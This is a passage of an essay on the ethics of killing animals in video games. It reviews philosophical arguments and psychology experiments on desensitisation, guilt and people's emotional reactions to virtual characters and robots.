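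Most players, however, kill animals for the meat, the pelt or the points. When another reader asked about killing a saintly character just to get a valuable item, Bartel answered that this isn't objectionable if the player has no vicious attitude. By that standard, nearly all the killing in Minecraft is not objectionable either.

But this exemption is less convincing for animals. People seldom harm real cows out of hatred; they want beef and leather and don't think much about the cow. If that indifference is a moral fault, a player who kills a Minecraft cow for its leather, without malice, may be acting out the same indifference. Acting out an attitude isn't the same as having it, and a committed vegetarian can play a butcher. Still, a player's lack of malice is a weaker defense when the victim is a cow than when it is a person.

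Tillson goes further than Bartel and argues that simulating wrongdoing is always at least somewhat wrong, whatever the player's motives or the effects, because it is disrespectful. He thinks this would be true even for the last person on Earth. The argument is plausible when a player gives the victims a colleague's face, because the player is disrespecting the colleague, but a Minecraft pig doesn't depict any particular pig. Tillson extends the argument even to simulated violence that would be justified in real life, which is harder to accept. If shooting a real deer to feed a hungry family doesn't disrespect the deer, pretending to do so doesn't seem disrespectful either.

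### Why violence against animals might be worse

Most people would expect violence against game humans to be the more serious matter, because killing a real human is worse than killing a real pig. Coghlan and Sparrow think that in general it is the other way round. Their argument, which they set out for a general audience in Pursuit, runs roughly like this:

1. Games present both humans and animals as things to kill for fun, but they present animals as more disposable.
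2. Real animals' moral standing is already widely disregarded, while that of real humans mostly isn't.
3. A game is more likely to reinforce disrespect that is already common than to create disrespect that society condemns.
4. Violence against game animals is therefore more likely to promote disrespect for the real ones.
5. That makes it, in general, more troubling than violence against game humans.

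There is good evidence that games treat animals as more disposable than humans. In Dragon Age: Inquisition, the player's companions approve or disapprove of many choices but seem not to mind when the player kills harmless wild animals. Van Ooijen (2019) notes in *Hunting, Killing, Crafting* that searching a dead human in Fallout 3 yields belongings, such as weapons and money, while searching a dead animal yields its meat. The makers of Assassin's Creed III let players skin animals but dropped a plan to let them scalp human enemies because it felt tasteless.

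Human characters can be just as expendable, though. A player of Grand Theft Auto may run over a dozen pedestrians on the way to a mission, gaining nothing and setting off a police chase. The main difference is that an animal's body is useful, so the game gives the player a standing reason to kill it.

The claim about real animals is also hard to deny. Van Ooijen cites a figure that American agriculture alone kills ten billion animals a year, and few of those deaths trouble anyone. But some humans are widely disregarded too. Coghlan accepts this in The Veterinarian's *Virtual animals* (2021). He says that children and minority groups are more vulnerable than other people, and suggests this may be why games often don't let players single them out for especially violent treatment. If he is right, designers already believe something like his argument. His point also makes moral concern depend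 on how badly society treats a group, so some violence against game humans could be as troubling as violence against game animals.

The argument depends most on the third step, that a game is more likely to reinforce disrespect that people already have. This step is plausible. A boy who shoots pedestrians in a game lives among people who would be horrified if he shot a real one, while a boy who kills a pig in Minecraft may eat a ham sandwich afterwards without anyone objecting. But if everyone around him already treats pigs as food, the game may have very little effect on his attitude. A common and unchallenged attitude may be easy to reinforce, or it may already be about as strong as it will get.

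Coghlan and Sparrow could answer that even a tiny effect would matter, because indifference to animals is so easy to act on. Laws, neighbours and conscience discourage someone who cares slightly less about people from hurting them, but someone who cares slightly less about chickens can simply buy cheaper eggs. As a made-up example, suppose that 100 million people play a game and that one in every 1,000 of them eats one more factory-farmed chicken a year as a result. That would be 100,000 more chickens a year, though no player would notice that the game had changed him. The example shows that a small effect could be serious, but it isn't evidence that games have such an effect.

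They might also defend their conclusion without relying on effects. Tillson describes the philosopher Stephanie Patridge's argument that some games have a demeaning meaning, for example about women, that anyone sensitive to how society treats women would recognise. A game that shows pigs as walking pork chops might demean pigs in the same way. But Patridge's argument relies on a shared moral reality, and most people don't think treating pigs as food demeans them. This version will convince people who already think farming pigs is seriously wrong, but probably not others.

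### The horse and the deer

Coghlan also objects to games that invite players to look after pets while killing harmless farm and wild animals. He thinks even Minecraft can do this. A player can tame a wolf with bones, keep it as a companion, and take it along to slaughter sheep.

In Pursuit, Coghlan and Sparrow cite the honour points for Arthur's horse as an example of how a game can encourage respect for animals. But the game punishes Arthur for killing his own horse and pays him for a deer's pelt, so it makes the same distinction that Coghlan criticises. A player could learn from it that animals matter when they belong to him and are useful. Arthur's small loss of honour for leaving a wounded animal to suffer is a better example, since it applies to animals that nobody owns.

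The original Red Dead Redemption, from 2010, marked the distinction with bounties. Van Ooijen reports that killing someone's dog put a bounty of $3 on the player's head, against $5 for a tame horse, $20 for cattle and $40 for an innocent person. Killing wild animals brought no bounty. The amounts for animals protect property rather than favouring pets, since the bounty for a dog is lower than for a cow.

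Some unequal treatment of animals is reasonable in real life. A woman who takes in a dog owes it food and company that she doesn't owe to every dog, much as parents owe more to their own children. But these extra duties don't justify treating a pig however she likes, since not being a pet doesn't make the pig's pain any milder.

Scores such as honour are a crude way to teach morality. Neely observes that these scores rarely reflect why a player did something, and that players can learn to manage them as they manage ammunition. She also gives an example of a game that may give animals too much moral weight. In Arcanum, a farmer asks the player to kill wild animals that are ruining his crops, and a player who agrees becomes less virtuous. Neely questions this moral because it ignores the farmer's livelihood and because the game gives no other way to complete the task.

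### What experiments have found

Coghlan told the science magazine Cosmos that there is very little hard evidence that treating animals badly in games changes how people treat real ones. In one of the few experiments on the subject, *Killing Non-Human Animals in Video Games* (2012), Chittaro and Sioni tested whether killing game animals desensitises players, that is, weakens their reactions to violence that would normally upset them.

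In the researchers' phone game, wood ants crawl over a chair and the player squashes them with a finger before they can destroy it. The researchers changed the game's code to make a second version in which the player touches purple rectangles instead, so the killing was almost the only difference between the two. Many earlier studies had compared a shooter with something like a puzzle game, so differences in speed, music or difficulty could have explained their results.

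Sensors measured the players' heart rate, the pulse of blood in a finger, how well their skin conducted electricity, and the activity of the facial muscles used for frowning and smiling. The players also marked on a grid how pleasant and how exciting they found the experience. To test for desensitisation, the researchers took the same bodily measurements while the players watched two violent videos (Sioni, 2014, *Stress Detection with Physiological Sensors for Evaluating Interactive Systems*). The researchers found no sign that squashing ants had dulled the players' reactions, but they did find signs that the rectangles might make the game less enjoyable.

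This is weak evidence that killing game animals is harmless. Most people feel little when they squash an insect that is eating the furniture, so the players may have felt little distaste to begin with. A short session with cartoon ants also can't show what happens to someone who spends 100 hours shooting and skinning deer. The researchers measured reactions to violent videos, not how much the players cared about ants or any other animal.

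Studies of violence against human characters in games are larger and more numerous, but their findings conflict. Tillson quotes a 2017 review for the American Psychological Association that found "clear and consistent adverse effects" on players' social behaviour and thinking, though too few studies had examined actual violence. In 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a study of about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds. They fixed their analysis in advance, used official ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked the teenagers' carers about aggressive behaviour. Those who played more violent games were no more aggressive. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence on desensitisation mixed.

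Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023) report one of the most careful experiments in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*. They had 89 men with little or no experience of violent games play Grand Theft Auto V over two weeks. One group of 45 had to kill as many characters as possible, and killed 2,845 each on average. The other 44 played a version without violence and photographed the characters. Before and after the two weeks, the men lay in a brain scanner and watched another person receive painful and painless electric shocks. They rated from 0 to 100 how painful each shock was for the person and how unpleasant it was for themselves.

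With each group's starting ratings taken into account, the men who killed in the game showed about 1.6 points less empathy in their ratings of the other person's pain than the men who took photographs. The researchers calculated that these results were about three times more likely if the violent game had no effect than if it reduced empathy. For ratings of the men's own discomfort, the results were nearly eight times more likely if the game had no effect. In the brain scans, three of six comparisons in regions linked to empathy favoured no effect and three were inconclusive.

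Lengersdorff and colleagues warn that longer play or more vulnerable players might give different results. Still, their study is good evidence that two weeks of simulated killing doesn't make an ordinary man noticeably less sensitive to another person's pain. This finding counts against Kant's claim as applied to games, because that claim is about how we treat people.

The study is much less informative about Coghlan and Sparrow's argument. The men began with strong empathy for the person receiving the shocks, and their lives outside the game reinforced it. Many people have no comparable empathy for a pig in a shed, which they never see. Aggression is also the wrong thing to measure, because someone can be gentle with other people and his own dog yet be indifferent to how the pigs he eats lived. If a game did persuade one player in 1,000 to eat one more chicken a year, a study of 89 people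 would almost certainly miss the effect.

Even studies that use virtual animals have mostly focused on people. In *Failure to Demonstrate That Playing Violent Video Games Diminishes Prosocial Behavior*, a 2013 study, some participants spent 20 minutes feeding, cleaning and playing with the animals in World of Zoo. The study tested whether games affect how willing people are to help others, not whether looking after virtual animals makes anyone kinder to real ones.

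*Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, a 2023 experiment that didn't involve games, reports that encouraging people to see animals as capable of experience reduced their stated willingness to harm animals for human purposes. The result is tentative because the uncertainty ranges for the overall effects included zero. If the effect is real, a game that shows animals as things without experiences might make players more willing to harm real animals. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of Lengersdorff and colleagues. Half the players would hunt the deer in Red Dead Redemption 2 and half would photograph them, and weeks later the researchers would compare what the two groups ate or gave to animal charities.

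### Killing the last bison

If games can teach indifference to animals, they can presumably teach regard for them too. The best-known example comes from the original Red Dead Redemption. The program keeps adding new animals however many the player kills, except in the Great Plains, where it doesn't replace a herd of 20 bison, called buffalo in the game. Nothing warns the player of this, and when the last one dies, the game awards an achievement called "Manifest Destiny".

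The achievement's name refers to the belief that Americans had a God-given right to expand westward. In the 19th century, that expansion helped reduce the number of real bison to about a thousand. Van Ooijen argues that the achievement shocks players because the rest of the game has led them to expect an endless supply of animals. He quotes an ecologist, Steve Stanley, who says many players were shocked when they realised the bison weren't coming back.

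The design doesn't guarantee this reaction. Grand Theft Auto IV has 200 diseased pigeons that don't come back either, and when the player kills the last one, a message congratulates him on making the city cleaner. Once players knew about the "Manifest Destiny" achievement, some presumably shot the bison just to collect it. And a player who does feel the shock may regret the loss of a species without caring about any individual bison. He could then go back to shooting deer, which can't be wiped out in the game.

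Games can show more of an animal's own life. In Shelter, the player is a mother badger trying to keep her young alive, and Coghlan mentions another game that follows a hedgehog called Leo. Seeing the world from a hedgehog's height might encourage someone to check a bonfire for hedgehogs before lighting it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A gentler game isn't necessarily more respectful of animals, either. In The Sims 3, meat grows on bushes, so players don't have to think about where real meat comes from. Far Cry 3 splatters blood across the screen when the player skins an animal, and the hero often groans in disgust. Van Ooijen thinks the blood is useful because it connects the leather with the body it came from. In Minecraft, a killed pig vanishes and leaves pork chops, while in Red Dead Redemption 2 Arthur skins deer with a knife. By van Ooijen's reasoning, Minecraft may do more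 to hide what happens to real animals, especially from a child who has never seen a slaughterhouse.

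## Experiments on guilt and distress at virtual harm

Players who were shocked to have shot the last bison in Red Dead Redemption knew no real bison had died. Psychologists have provoked similar reactions in the laboratory with game soldiers, a virtual woman, a toy dinosaur and pictures of wounded faces. Few of their experiments involve game animals, so we have to infer how people react to them from how people react to humanlike characters and animal-like robots.

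### Guilt after shooting game soldiers

In *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model*, the media psychologist Tilo Hartmann reviews several experiments on guilt that he ran with colleagues. In one, people played a modified version of the shooter Operation Flashpoint. Everyone first watched a scene in which United Nations soldiers approach a torture camp to shut it down. The researchers then randomly assigned each player to fight either as a UN soldier or as a paramilitary defending the camp. Both groups shot soldiers on the other side, but the camp's defenders reported more guilt.

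In 2010 Hartmann, Toz and Brandon reanalysed the results and found that the more empathetic players in particular felt guiltier about unjustified violence. They also ran an experiment in which some players knew nothing about the characters they shot, while others knew their names, jobs, family status and preferences. Players who knew these details felt guiltier, especially the more empathetic ones. Grizzard (2014) replicated the effect of unjustified violence on guilt with players who took the part of a terrorist.

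The torture-camp experiment is weaker evidence of concern for the victims than it first appears. Both groups shot soldiers who looked equally alive. Hartmann argues that a good cause cancels the guilt that shooting would otherwise bring, but the defenders may simply have disliked fighting for torturers, even in pretence. The experiment with names and jobs is more informative because the players' role stayed the same and only their knowledge of the victims changed. Researchers could try something similar with a hunting game by letting the player watch a deer raise a fawn before the season opens.

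### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

Players who rate their own guilt may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, therefore also measured people's physical reactions and behavior. In the 1960s, Milgram told people to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of the 40 subjects went up to 450 volts.

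In the 2006 version, 34 staff and students at University College London knew from the start that the stranger was a computer character. Each sat in a room whose walls were screens, with a fake shock machine on the desk. Twenty-three of them saw and heard a virtual woman behind a window, who cried out at the shocks and protested that she had never agreed to this. Near the end, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 met her briefly before a partition closed, and then received her answers as text, with no protests.

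| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 of 23 | 11 of 11 |
| Had wanted to stop | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Average heart rate before the test | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Average heart rate early in the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Average heart rate late in the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Typical wait when she didn't answer question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

The instructions said to treat silence as a wrong answer, so participants had no practical reason to wait for a reply. Yet eight of those who could see her repeated question 28, and one called "Hello? Hello?" before telling the experimenter that she wasn't answering. Some said afterwards that they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening.

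The study can't show which feature of the woman upset people, because those who communicated by text lost the sight of her, her voice and her protests all at once. Five of the 12 who had wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, which may have affected how they behaved. The figures also leave out a participant who stopped after five shocks, so they may understate how many people were reluctant.

Slater and colleagues suggest that people knew explicitly that they were hurting nobody, but had an "implicit knowledge" that they were causing distress. "Knowledge" is the wrong word if the virtual woman felt nothing, since nobody can know something false. It is safer to say that they had a strong impression of causing distress, which persisted despite what they knew. Even a faint cue may be enough to create this impression. In a pilot version, the woman showed no discomfort, but one of the three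 people tested thought he could see some.

Two people in the 2006 study admitted stressing the right answers to help the woman. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, tested whether people generally do this. They had 40 male students give shocks to a virtual man and measured how loudly they read each word. The screen showed the right answer in capitals, which alone might make people stress it, so another 20 students read the same words with no virtual man present.

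Students in the comparison group, who read to nobody, pronounced the right answer about 3.9 decibels louder than the other words. Students giving shocks emphasized it by about 1.9 decibels more than that if the researchers had first asked them about student life, and 3.3 more if they had first asked about science. The smaller increase could be due to chance, and the comparison group took part later and was about five years older. Still, the results suggest that some of the students giving shocks were discreetly trying to help the virtual man by emphasizing the right answer.

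### A toy dinosaur and a wounded face

Pleo, a robot dinosaur sold as a toy, is closer to a game animal. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people one video of somebody treating a Pleo kindly and another of somebody torturing it. Some viewers had played with the robot for ten minutes beforehand, and the rest had never seen it. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that the study had forty volunteers and that the robot cried and choked when people abused it.

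The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal. They also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings than after the friendly video, and expressed concern for the robot. The arousal might have been a reaction to the choking noises, which are unpleasant whoever makes them, but that wouldn't explain the concern. Viewers who had played with Pleo reacted no differently from those who hadn't. People may learn less about a toy from playing with it for ten minutes than they learn about a game character from its name, job and family.

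In *Faces of Emotion*, Menne and Schwab (2018) repeated the comparison with 62 people, each of whom saw only one kind of video, and recorded their facial movements. Their reported feelings matched the earlier results, and those who saw the torture lowered their brows more often. But people in both groups also raised the corners of their mouths as if smiling. Smiling at a suffering creature isn't reliable evidence of enjoyment. Some of the people who gave shocks to the virtual woman also giggled when she protested.

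The robot's appearance seems to matter a great deal. *Facing Social Robots* reports that a mistreated Pleo, a robot dinosaur, drew more pity than a humanlike robot called Reeti, and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner drew the least. There is no reason to think the dinosaur suffers more than the vacuum cleaner, but knowing this does not prevent the reaction. In IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten recalls the robot dinosaur video that inspired the experiments. The idea amused her, but she "felt kind of bad for the little dinosaur robot".

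In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) showed people images of robotic and humanlike faces, some with a wound and some without. People credited the wounded faces with more capacity to feel, and more capacity to plan and act. This happened with both kinds of face, regardless of how much mind people saw in the unharmed versions. The increase in perceived capacity to feel was statistically associated with the impression that the face could feel pain. The faces were still images, which, like recordings, contain no process that could respond to an injury.

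One explanation is that people think of a wrong as needing a wrongdoer and a victim, so when they see somebody act cruelly, they infer a victim who can suffer. In earlier experiments, people who read about deliberate harm to a robot or a dead person rated the victim as more capable of feeling pain, and the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* reports the same tendency. A corpse feels nothing, so when people attribute more of a mind to something after seeing it harmed, that isn't evidence that it has one.

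Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot experiment with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about George, a robot whose caretaker either oiled its circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Those who read about the stabbing thought George more capable of pain. Whether the description said that George could detect and show emotions made no clear difference.

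Reading about the stabbing had two opposing effects on how much mind people saw in George. Seeing George as able to feel pain made people credit it with more of a mind. But among people who thought George equally capable of pain, those who had read about the stabbing tended to see less of a mind in it. The researchers conclude that cruelty makes people humanise a robot and dehumanise it at the same time. A player who has just shot a deer might likewise pity it more and also see it more as an object.

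### Hartmann's account of guilt and enjoyment

These results make it puzzling that so many people enjoy violent games. Players usually explain that they know the game isn't real, but the people who gave shocks to the virtual woman knew that too. Hartmann proposes a different explanation, which has four parts:

1. People automatically respond to game characters as if they were social beings with minds, even though they know better.
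2. Most people learn to treat beings with minds decently, so while playing they feel that the characters deserve decent treatment.
3. Hurting a character for no good reason therefore causes guilt or distress, which spoils the fun.
4. Games supply cues that make the violence feel acceptable, so players can enjoy it.

The first part relies on a distinction between two ways of processing information. One is fast and automatic and responds to eyes, voices and lifelike movement. The other is slower and checks what we see against what we know. Hartmann thinks the fast process makes a player perceive a character as alive, while the slower one makes the player aware that it isn't. This would explain why reactions to virtual characters often follow the same pattern as reactions to real people but are weaker. In one experiment he describes, an aggressive outburst from a virtual character caused stress,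 but the same behaviour from a real person caused much more.

The list of cues comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it to explain how people take part in real atrocities without condemning themselves. Nearly all of Hartmann's evidence concerns human characters, but it isn't hard to think of versions for animals:

| Bandura's cue | A possible version in a game with animals |
|---|---|
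| Moral justification | The player kills a wolf to save a village |
| Euphemistic labelling | The game calls shooting deer "harvesting" |
| Advantageous comparison | A quick shot seems mild beside what the wolf did to a shepherd |
| Blaming the victim | The bear attacked first |
| Displacing responsibility | A farmer ordered the killing |
| Spreading responsibility | Hundreds of players are killing the same boars |
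| Hiding the consequences | A dead pig vanishes and leaves clean meat |
| Dehumanisation | The rats come in a swarm, with nothing to tell them apart |

Dehumanising propaganda that calls people vermin relies on its audience already thinking that killing vermin is fine, so a game about killing rats doesn't need to degrade them first. If Hartmann is right, players may need fewer excuses for shooting animals than for shooting people, and a lack of guilt about killing game animals may partly reflect how people regard real ones.

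Such cues are common in war games. Hartmann cites a survey of 189 military shooters, 64% of which were set in the Second World War, where most players know which side they want to win. Among 14 top-ranked shooters, the most common cues were hidden or distorted consequences, dehumanisation and moral justification. Players often complain when a game removes these cues. In one mission of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II, the player joins a massacre of civilians at an airport. The mission upset many people who happily shot soldiers in the rest of the game.

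The experiments fit well with the claim that cues reduce guilt. It is less certain that players first see a mind in every character and then need an excuse for hurting it. Hartmann admits that experienced players may learn to see characters as unreal automatically, or may concentrate so hard on aiming that they see only targets. Krcmar and Eden point out in *Cognitive Load in Video Games* that players also use slow, deliberate thinking to choose weapons and collect points. In their view, this thinking helps people enjoy the violence, and suppressing it makes it harder to behave immorally in a game.

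### Feeling for what nobody believes is real

Philosophers were arguing about a similar puzzle long before these experiments. In 1975 Colin Radford asked how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Three claims all seem true but can't all be:

- Readers pity Anna.
- To pity someone, a person must believe that she really suffers.
- Readers don't believe that Anna really suffers, because they know she never existed.

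Radford supported the claim about belief with the example of a man who tells you a harrowing story about his sister. You feel terrible for her until he says he has no sister and made the story up. Then your pity stops or turns into annoyance. Radford concluded that our pity for Anna Karenina is natural but inconsistent, because we feel as though somebody has suffered while knowing that nobody has. By the same reasoning, a player who feels guilty about a virtual deer is irrational, though in a way that most people are.

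Kendall Walton denied that readers literally pity Anna Karenina. His example was Charles, who watches a film in which green slime slides towards the camera. Charles's heart pounds and he grips his chair, but he doesn't run away or call the police. Walton thought Charles was playing a game of make-believe with the film, as a child does when her father pretends to be a monster. Charles's racing heart is real, but he is afraid of the slime only within the make-believe. Similarly, a player who shoots a virtual deer might feel a real pang while only pretending to be guilty of killing an animal.

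This suits video games, where the player has a role. It is harder to apply to the people who stopped giving shocks to the virtual woman, because stopping was like running out of the cinema. Walton could answer that they stopped because the pang was unpleasant, as somebody might leave a film that was too frightening. But some of them also tried to help her, and one seemed worried that she wasn't answering. It would be odd to call all of this make-believe, since they had come to take part in an experiment, not to play.

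Others, including Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll, deny that emotion requires belief and hold that a vivid thought can be enough. Someone standing behind a solid railing at the top of a cliff may feel afraid when she thinks of falling, even if she doesn't believe she will fall. *Game Violence and Moral Distress* (Wagener and Melzer, 2024) reports an online experiment with 313 people in which watching a clip of a violent game or reading a violent text caused more moral distress than watching a non-violent video. The readers saw no lifelike face and pressed no buttons, so words that made them think about violence were apparently enough to distress them.

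This seems the best of the three answers for players. It accepts that their distress is real without making them irrational, and it explains why the distress can last after they remind themselves that nobody is hurt. Radford's example of the invented sister shows that pity can stop when people learn that a story is untrue, but readers still cry for Anna Karenina even though they know from the first page that she is invented.

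A simulated fly differs from Anna because it is a real process running on a computer, while the novel contains no process that could be her suffering. Somebody who pities the fly might be pitying an imaginary insect, as a reader pities Anna. Or she might believe that the program itself could be in pain, which would be ordinary pity based on a belief that may be true or false. Measuring her heart rate would not show which kind of pity she feels.

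### What players' feelings show

A player can feel bad about hurting a creature without having moral concern for it. Suppose a woman plays a game in which guard dogs yelp when she shoots them, and one yelp sounds exactly like her own dog, which died last month. She feels awful, so she turns off the sound and keeps shooting dogs for another hour. She felt grief for her own dog, but she never treated the interests of the dogs in the game as a reason to stop.

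Feeling nothing for a creature also doesn't show that a person thinks it can't suffer. For example, a man might find shrimp ugly and feel nothing when he looks at one, but still give £20 a month to a charity that tries to make the deaths of farmed shrimp less painful, because he has read the evidence and thinks they may well feel pain.

Feelings can also fade while beliefs stay the same. *Repeated play reduces video games' ability to elicit guilt* describes an experiment in which people played a game over several days, as either a moral or an immoral character. The game made them feel less guilty over time. On the fifth day everybody played a new game as a terrorist, and those who had played the immoral character felt less guilt in that game too. Presumably they had got used to hurting game characters without changing their minds about whether the characters can suffer.

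### Paying to spare a creature

Choices are better evidence of concern than feelings, but only if the person choosing gives something up and doesn't also benefit. The people who stopped giving shocks to the virtual woman gave up little by leaving and escaped an unpleasant situation, so they may have left for her sake or for their own.

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found a way to separate these motives. Volunteers watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others were free to leave. Among those free to leave, most who felt little empathy for her left, but most who felt a lot still offered to take the shocks.

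A researcher could adapt this for a game animal. Suppose a player has raised a virtual wolf, and overnight, with the screen off, the program will simulate somebody beating it unless she pays £5. The researcher could vary whether she has to watch, whether anybody will learn what she chose, and whether the computer simulates the wolf or just plays a recording of it.

| When she pays | Most likely reason |
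|---|---|
| Only if she would have to watch | To spare herself distress |
| Only if other people will know | To look kind |
| In private with the screen off, even for a recording | She dislikes what the beating expresses |
| In private with the screen off, for the simulation but not the recording | Concern for the wolf |

Paying for the simulated wolf would show that she gives weight to the possibility that it can suffer, but not that it can. She might refuse without being callous, because she is sure that the wolf feels nothing or would rather give the £5 to an animal shelter.

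In *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots are unaffected by robots' negative emotional displays*, Hsieh and Cross had people play a prisoner's dilemma against robots. Each player in this game gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Robots' displays of anger or sadness didn't change people's tendency to cooperate. This suggests that emotional displays don't always affect what people do, though a person might pity a sad robot and still doubt that winning points would help it.

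Wieringa and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer to testing concern. People hesitated longer to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its life. But hesitating takes little effort, and it would be stronger evidence of concern if they paid for the robot to stay safe after they had gone home.

### Designing creatures to arouse the right feelings

The experiments suggest that designers can raise or lower people's sympathy for a creature by giving it a wound, a name or an animal's face, regardless of what it can feel. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose that designers should make artificial beings that arouse emotional reactions fitting their actual capacities and moral status. A designer can get this wrong by making people feel too much, too little or the wrong emotion, such as amusement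 at a creature in distress.

The deer in Red Dead Redemption 2 almost certainly feels nothing, but its cries can make players feel as though they have hurt an animal, so it would seem to arouse too much feeling. To follow the policy strictly, Rockstar might make the cries less harrowing or the deer less lifelike, so that players don't mistake it for something that needs protection.

One objection is that the deer also depicts real deer, which can suffer. If even a clumsy shot in a game killed a deer instantly and silently, players' feelings would fit the program better, but the game would give them a less accurate idea of hunting. Schwitzgebel and Sebo could reply that pity for real deer isn't misplaced just because a game prompted it, provided that players don't think the program needs protecting. That seems a reasonable exception for fiction, but it makes the policy harder to apply, because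 designers would have to know whether players pity real deer or the simulated one, and they couldn't tell that from seeing a player wince.

The policy is more useful for a program that might feel something but doesn't look as if it could. Suppose a company tests insecticides on a simulated fly far more complete than any that exists today, and the staff see only a column of numbers. If there were a realistic chance that the fly could suffer, the staff would feel too little sympathy for it. The company could add a picture of a fly that struggles whenever the simulation enters a state resembling pain.

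To do this properly, the designers would have to decide how worried the staff should be, and experts disagree. Anil Seth would say that the simulated fly feels nothing because it isn't alive, while a functionalist might think that it is suffering badly. It also isn't clear what kind of picture would arouse one-tenth of the pity due to a real fly. The designers could also misread the fly's states, just as someone might mistakenly treat every negative reward in a virtual rat as pain. The picture would then show the fly struggling when it was content.

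A written warning would avoid some of these problems because it could state the uncertainty directly, though it is much easier to ignore than a scream. It might also work on people who feel no distress. Most of those who saw the virtual woman kept giving shocks while their hearts raced, and some said they could continue only by telling themselves that nothing was really happening. If what people know can help them continue despite distress, it might also lead them to stop when they feel none.
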